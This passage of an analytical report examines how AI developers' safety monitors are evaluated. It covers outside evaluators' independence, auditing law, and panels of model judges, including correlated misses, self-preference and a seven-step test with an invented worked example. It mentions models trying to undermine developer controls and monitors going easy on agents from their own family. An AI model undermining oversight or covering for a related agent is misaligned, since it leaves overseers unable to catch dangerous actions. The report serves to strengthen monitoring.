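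Mowshowitz considers the four assessors credible and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. The programme's terms support his argument on access. Its results are harder to compare with the promise, because most of the work had not begun when he wrote in late November.

### What the evaluators can learn about monitors

Two of the planned assessments directly concern monitors. METR had already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and had preliminarily agreed to assess them again. It will also look for misbehaviour that the monitors may have missed in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning of a model that tried to undermine its developer's controls.

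These evaluators review the monitoring, but OpenAI and Anthropic still select the models, set the thresholds and receive the alarms. An evaluator can criticise a bad threshold but cannot change it.

The restrictions may also keep secret how monitors and agents are related. If one unreleased OpenAI model monitors another, Transluce cannot publish results about either. At Anthropic, whether a monitor and an agent descend from the same base model might count as an architectural detail, which METR is not allowed to see. Disclosing that two models share starting weights would reveal little about how either works, so a developer could do it with little commercial harm.

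### Money and personal ties

Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether the consultancy Accenture meets them depends on how strictly Anthropic reads them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but a critical report could damage a partnership it wants to keep. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

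Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and workspace. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role from the other three firms. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which may be useful to OpenAI but gives the public less of an outside check.

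Personal ties are harder to rule out in a small field. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

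METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report provide some evidence on organisational independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions. After its feedback, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved some of their methodology, but changed none of their conclusions.

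By November, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose any redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then, and published that disagreement.

Social ties therefore did not stop METR from contradicting Anthropic on an important point. This was a fairly mild test, since the two agreed about the overall risk. It also doesn't answer the objection about authority, because METR can publish a criticism but cannot make Anthropic act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns more generally that evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence a company's decisions.

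All these arrangements involve a trade-off between independence from the developer and access to it. An outsider with no ties to a developer may not know which logs to request or which engineer understands the monitor. A team that spends months in the developer's offices will learn this, but may also start to adopt the company's reasoning. Rotating staff and funding from outside the industry would help the team stay independent without losing much of this knowledge.

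### What the law requires

The September promises are voluntary, and so is the White House accord that leading AI companies signed the same month, which commits them to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. State legislators have also begun to address auditing, with Illinois's SB 315 on independent audits and California's AB 1405 on the registration of auditors. Both deal with the people who examine an AI company but leave open which model monitors its agents.

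The European Union's AI Act goes into more detail about independence, but mainly for certification. Article 31 requires the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems to be independent of the provider and its competitors. By that standard, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could certify the other. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to conduct and document adversarial tests. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

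Neither article sets conditions on the relation between an agent and the model that monitors it. A developer could comply with both and still have every agent monitored by a copy of itself. An auditor could object to this only after learning which model the developer uses.

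## Mixed panels and tests of a monitor's independence

A developer that does not trust any single monitor can run several and combine their verdicts. If the monitors come from different model families, the panel reduces the effect of each monitor's bias towards its own family. The number of dangerous actions the panel catches depends on the rule for combining verdicts and on how often the monitors miss the same ones.

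### Votes, averages and the any-alarm rule

A panel can block an action when more than half of its monitors flag it (majority vote), when at least one does (any-alarm), or only when all of them do (all-alarm). The table compares these rules for three hypothetical monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions and flag 5% of harmless ones. In the correlated columns, the monitors share a single verdict in a random half of cases and judge independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two monitors.

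| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Any alarm | 0.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| All alarm | 27.1% | 0.01% | 18.6% | 2.5% |

The any-alarm rule cuts misses a hundredfold when the monitors are independent but only halves them when the monitors are correlated. The correlated panel still raises almost twice as many false alarms as a single monitor.

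An average also reflects how strongly each monitor objects. With a threshold of 5, risk ratings of 9, 4 and 4 average 5.7, so the panel blocks an action that a majority vote would pass. Ratings of 6, 6 and 1 average 4.3, so the panel passes an action that a majority vote would block. Averaging works only if the monitors use the scale in similar ways, because a monitor with more extreme ratings has more influence on the result.

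In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the any-alarm rule on database queries. Six open models each wrote 82 queries, and every possible panel of those models reviewed all 492. A panel accepted a query only if every member called it correct. The researchers checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query.

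Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three did slightly better. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more of the correct ones. Five of the six models had solved almost all the tasks, so the set probably contained few wrong queries, and the measured rates of accepting them may be imprecise.

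The results also depended on which model had written the query. The largest GPT-OSS model accepted correct queries by CodeLlama 34B more than 80 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Across queries from all six query-writing models combined, no single judge's gap reached 40 points. CodeLlama could not distinguish its own correct queries from its wrong ones. Ullah and Serwadda therefore advise developers to test a panel on output from the model it will review.

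### The effective number of judges

A correlated panel carries less information than its size suggests. Suppose *n* judges give scores with the same variance *v*, and any two judges' scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is *v* · (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*. The average of *m* independent scores has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

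Five judges with ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a hundred such judges count as just under two.

The formula describes averages and can mislead a developer who uses an any-alarm rule. If five monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and are correlated in the same way as those in the table, about 5% of dangerous actions get past all five. Treating them as 1.7 independent monitors would predict only about 2%. Directly counting the actions that all five miss is safer.

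### From three judges to thirty-two

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed the mixed panel as a cheaper and fairer replacement for GPT-4 as a judge. The panel had three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's majority verdict agreed with human graders better than GPT-4's did, with kappas of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

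The panel's errors relative to human scores also varied less. Across two sets of questions that take several searches to answer, their standard deviation was 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Averaging reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges adds six points to its own model's score, the panel's average for that model still rises by two points, while a model with no judge from its family on the panel gets no increase.

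Part of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from the instructions GPT-4 was given. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone reached 0.75, almost as high as the panel's 0.76.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a mixed panel provides. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

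The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need the correct answers to know which judge was best. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised the panel's score on the first dataset by only 0.2 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

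Choosing judges from different families did not solve the problem. The correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. But the same-family figure comes from only two pairs of models, and belonging to the same family mattered more when the judges had to choose between two answers.

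Some of the correlation comes from ambiguity in the sentence pairs. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and a judge that gives a reasonable minority answer is marked wrong. Even ten labels drawn independently from the human answers counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 judges on the same measure. Ambiguity does not explain all of the correlation, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

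*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the measurement to 32 judges on the same three collections of sentences. The judges counted as 1.97 to 2.23 votes, about the same as Kohli's nine judges. The number depends on what the panel is for. When the aim was to reproduce how human opinion divided, the judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

The same team found that a panel of the most accurate judges was never the best choice. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two members with models whose errors were less similar to the others' raised the team's measure of diversity by 25 to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed models ranked among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. A weaker model with different errors can therefore be useful on a panel even if it would be a poor monitor on its own, because the other members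 supply the skill it lacks.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that measured errors were a better guide to independence than family names. A Gemma judge's errors resembled those of a large Qwen judge more than a smaller Qwen judge's did. The researchers also replaced the large Qwen judge's verdicts with those of teams in which an auditor checked what other models proposed. The team whose errors were least like the judge's gained 10.0 points, while the team whose errors were most like them gained 3.0. The more successful team used only Qwen models, with the large one as proposer and the smaller one as auditor. However, the smaller Qwen judge alone matched the best combination.

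The best rule may depend on how a panel's judges fail. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) requires 75% agreement for panels with weakly related errors, and uses different rules for panels that fail together, either in general or on a particular group of cases. A developer has to find out which kind of panel it has to use such a scheme.

### How the choice of judges changes results

Awuni and colleagues measured how much a panel's membership affects its decisions. They compared other panels with a balanced one that had one judge from each of their four model families. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 20.8%).

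Favouritism may not explain all of that 18.5%. A changed outcome can hurt the related candidate as well as help it, and removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2 to 13.4% of outcomes. A panel with only the Gemma judge differed from the reference in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because that judge often picked the first answer.

The child-safety benchmark CAREBench tests different rules for combining judges' verdicts against human labels. Its three judges rate each response's risk from 1 to 5. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues give 70% of the weight to Claude Opus 4.6, 25% to GPT-5.4 and 5% to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and flag a response if the weighted average is at least 1.7. This rule had a kappa of 0.55 with the human labels, compared with 0.50 for an equally weighted average. When the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts instead, kappa was 0.46 both for a majority vote and for a rule that flags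 a response if any judge does. Two parents who labelled the same responses had a kappa of 0.52 with each other.

The weighted rule's lead is small and may shrink on new cases, because the team chose the weights and threshold that best matched the human labels. The weights also let Opus largely decide the result. When the other two judges give a 1, Opus can flag a response with a 2, GPT-5.4 needs a 4, and Gemini cannot flag one even with a 5. Even if the three judges' errors were independent, averaging their scores with these weights would be equivalent to averaging only 1.8 equally weighted judges.

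Opus is also one of the models under test, so it has most of the weight when the panel judges its own responses. The team checked whether this affected the results by recalculating them without the Opus judge. Opus still had one of the lower failure rates and GPT-5.4 one of the higher ones. Equal weights would be a safer default for a developer with few human labels, who would have little evidence to justify unequal ones.

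### A test procedure

Awuni and colleagues recommend five checks for panels that compare pairs of answers, including judging each pair in both orders and recording how predictable each answer is to each judge. A monitor that rates single actions needs a somewhat different test, which a developer could run in seven steps.

1. Record the lineage of every agent and monitor, and write "unknown" wherever the developer has not disclosed it.
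2. Have several monitors rate the same actions by several agents, including at least one agent with no known tie to any monitor. Use harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, since a monitor that flags everything misses nothing. Set aside any monitor that fails on obvious cases, as Yang and colleagues did with judges that could not recognise a much better answer.
3. Compare the monitors on one agent at a time, which cancels differences between the agents. Then subtract each monitor's general leniency, measured on the unrelated agent. Awuni's pairwise test did not need this subtraction because every judge had the same number of points to give out.
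4. Remove names, put the agents' explanations into a common style, and repeat the ratings. Leave code and commands unchanged.
5. Have the monitor rate actions it has just taken, in the format planned for deployment, as well as stored actions by others.
6. Check a sample of the verdicts against tests or human experts. Include actions that every monitor approved, because comparing monitors with one another cannot reveal a mistake they all make. If experts find no danger in 300 such actions chosen at random, the true share of dangerous ones is probably below 1%.
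7. Count the dangerous actions that each pair of monitors misses together.

The test needs many dangerous actions. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items, but his judges were wrong on roughly a third of them. A test of monitors that miss only 10% of dangerous actions would need more than 600 such actions to produce as many errors.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent from a company called Ash and wants to choose a monitor for it. The candidates are the same Ash model with different instructions and models from two other companies, Birch and Cedar. An agent from a fourth company, Dogwood, has no known tie to any of them. Experts have identified 400 dangerous patches from each agent, and the table shows how many each monitor misses when it reviews them in a fresh context. All the figures are invented.

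| Monitor | Ash agent's patches missed | Dogwood agent's patches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 96 (24%) | 56 (14%) |
| Birch | 60 (15%) | 44 (11%) |
| Cedar | 68 (17%) | 52 (13%) |

On the Ash agent's patches, the Ash monitor misses 24% and the other two monitors miss 16% on average, a gap of 8 points. On Dogwood's patches the gap is 2 points, which reflects the Ash monitor's general leniency. The remaining 6 points are extra leniency towards the Ash agent, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11 points. With only 100 patches from each agent, the interval would run from about −4 to 16 and the result would be inconclusive.

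After the developer removes names and style, the Ash monitor catches 14 of the Ash agent's patches that it had missed and misses 6 that it had caught. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so this result is not firm evidence that names or style caused the leniency.

The developer had also asked the Ash agent to rate each patch in the same conversation where it had written the patch. The agent missed 124 of its own patches this way, 28 more than in a fresh context. When the developer inserted Dogwood's patches into the conversation as though the Ash agent had written them, it missed 58, compared with 56 in a fresh context. A test on stored patches alone would not have revealed the 28 additional misses.

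The Ash and Birch monitors both miss 40 of the Ash agent's patches, compared with about 14 if their misses were independent. Ash and Cedar both miss 36, and Birch and Cedar both miss 35. The average correlation between two monitors' misses is 0.40, so the three monitors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. If an alarm from either monitor were enough to flag a patch, each pair would miss 9 to 10% of the patches. These results are too close to show which pair is best.

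The developer should not use the Ash monitor alone, especially not in the agent's own conversation. In a fresh context, Ash misses 9 percentage points more of the agent's dangerous patches than Birch does (interval about 5 to 13 points). This difference is enough to prefer Birch, provided Birch does not raise many more false alarms on harmless patches. The evidence that Ash favours its own agent is weaker, and the extra misses could instead occur because Ash and the agent fail to recognise the same problems. Adding Cedar to Birch would reduce the misses from 15% to about 9% but would raise more false alarms.

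### Causes of partiality and how to address them

| Cause | Separation that addresses it | Strength of the evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of its own work | Remove names and have a model from a third family reword explanations | Weak to moderate. Synonyms slightly reduced harmful choices in Mahbub and Feng's experiments, but hiding true names had little effect in the medical study. | Traces of style in the code, and opinions the monitor shares with the agent |
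| Familiar wording | Choose a monitor that finds the agent's work less predictable, or have the agent report in a fixed form | Moderate, but only an association. Predictability went with much of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. | Unsafe code that follows patterns common to all models |
| A shared conversation | Copy the action into a fresh context | Strong for the bias in ratings, which Khullar and colleagues found across several tasks. Thin for the number of extra faults a fresh session finds. | Shared family, training and gaps in knowledge |
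| Shared errors | Choose monitors by their measured joint misses, and add tests or human experts | Strong that errors overlap across companies, as Kohli and others found. Limited on how to choose the best partner for a given agent. | Dangers that every available model overlooks |
| Shared training data | Choose a monitor with a different base model that did not train on the agent's outputs, or the reverse | Moderate for judges that compare answers by models trained on their data. Untested for monitors. | Undisclosed sources and public datasets that both models used |
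| Control by the agent's developer | Let people outside the agent's team set thresholds and read alarms | Mostly practice in other industries, plus a few early outside reviews of AI companies | The developer's power to limit access or ignore findings |
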